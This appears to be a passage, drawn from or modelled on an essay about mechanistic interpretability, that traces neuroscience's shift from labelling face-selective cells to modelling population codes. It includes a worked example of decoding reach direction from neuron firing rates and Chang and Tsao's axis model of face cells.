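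*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a similar change in the questions neuroscientists asked. In the 1960s and 1970s, some neuroscientists proposed that cells selective for particular things, such as faces, explained how the brain represents objects. Such cells do exist, and later researchers confirmed that face-selective neurons contribute to the perception of faces by damaging, silencing or stimulating the relevant areas. But knowing what the neurons respond to and that they contribute to perception still did not explain what they compute or how other regions use the result.

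Population coding, which became influential in the 1980s, showed how a correct label for every cell can leave out the main variable. In the part of the brain that controls reaching, each cell fires most for one direction but also fires for many others. Suppose a cell that prefers rightward movements fires 8 spikes per second above its normal rate, and a cell that prefers upward movements fires 6 above its own. Adding an arrow of length 8 pointing right to an arrow of length 6 pointing up gives the direction of the reach, about 37 degrees above horizontal. The labels "right" and "up" are correct, but a researcher also needs the rule for combining the firing rates to find that direction.

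A population of neurons may carry information about a task variable even without cells that are selective for it. In the monkey prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. In artificial image networks, researchers found that a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task, although changing some interpretable neurons did alter the networks' behaviour.

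Neuroscientists needed explicit models of what face cells compute to describe them more precisely than with the label "face". In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao proposed that each face cell measures how far a face lies along one axis in a space of possible faces. In their model, identifying a person requires the joint activity of many cells, all of which had been correctly labelled "face".
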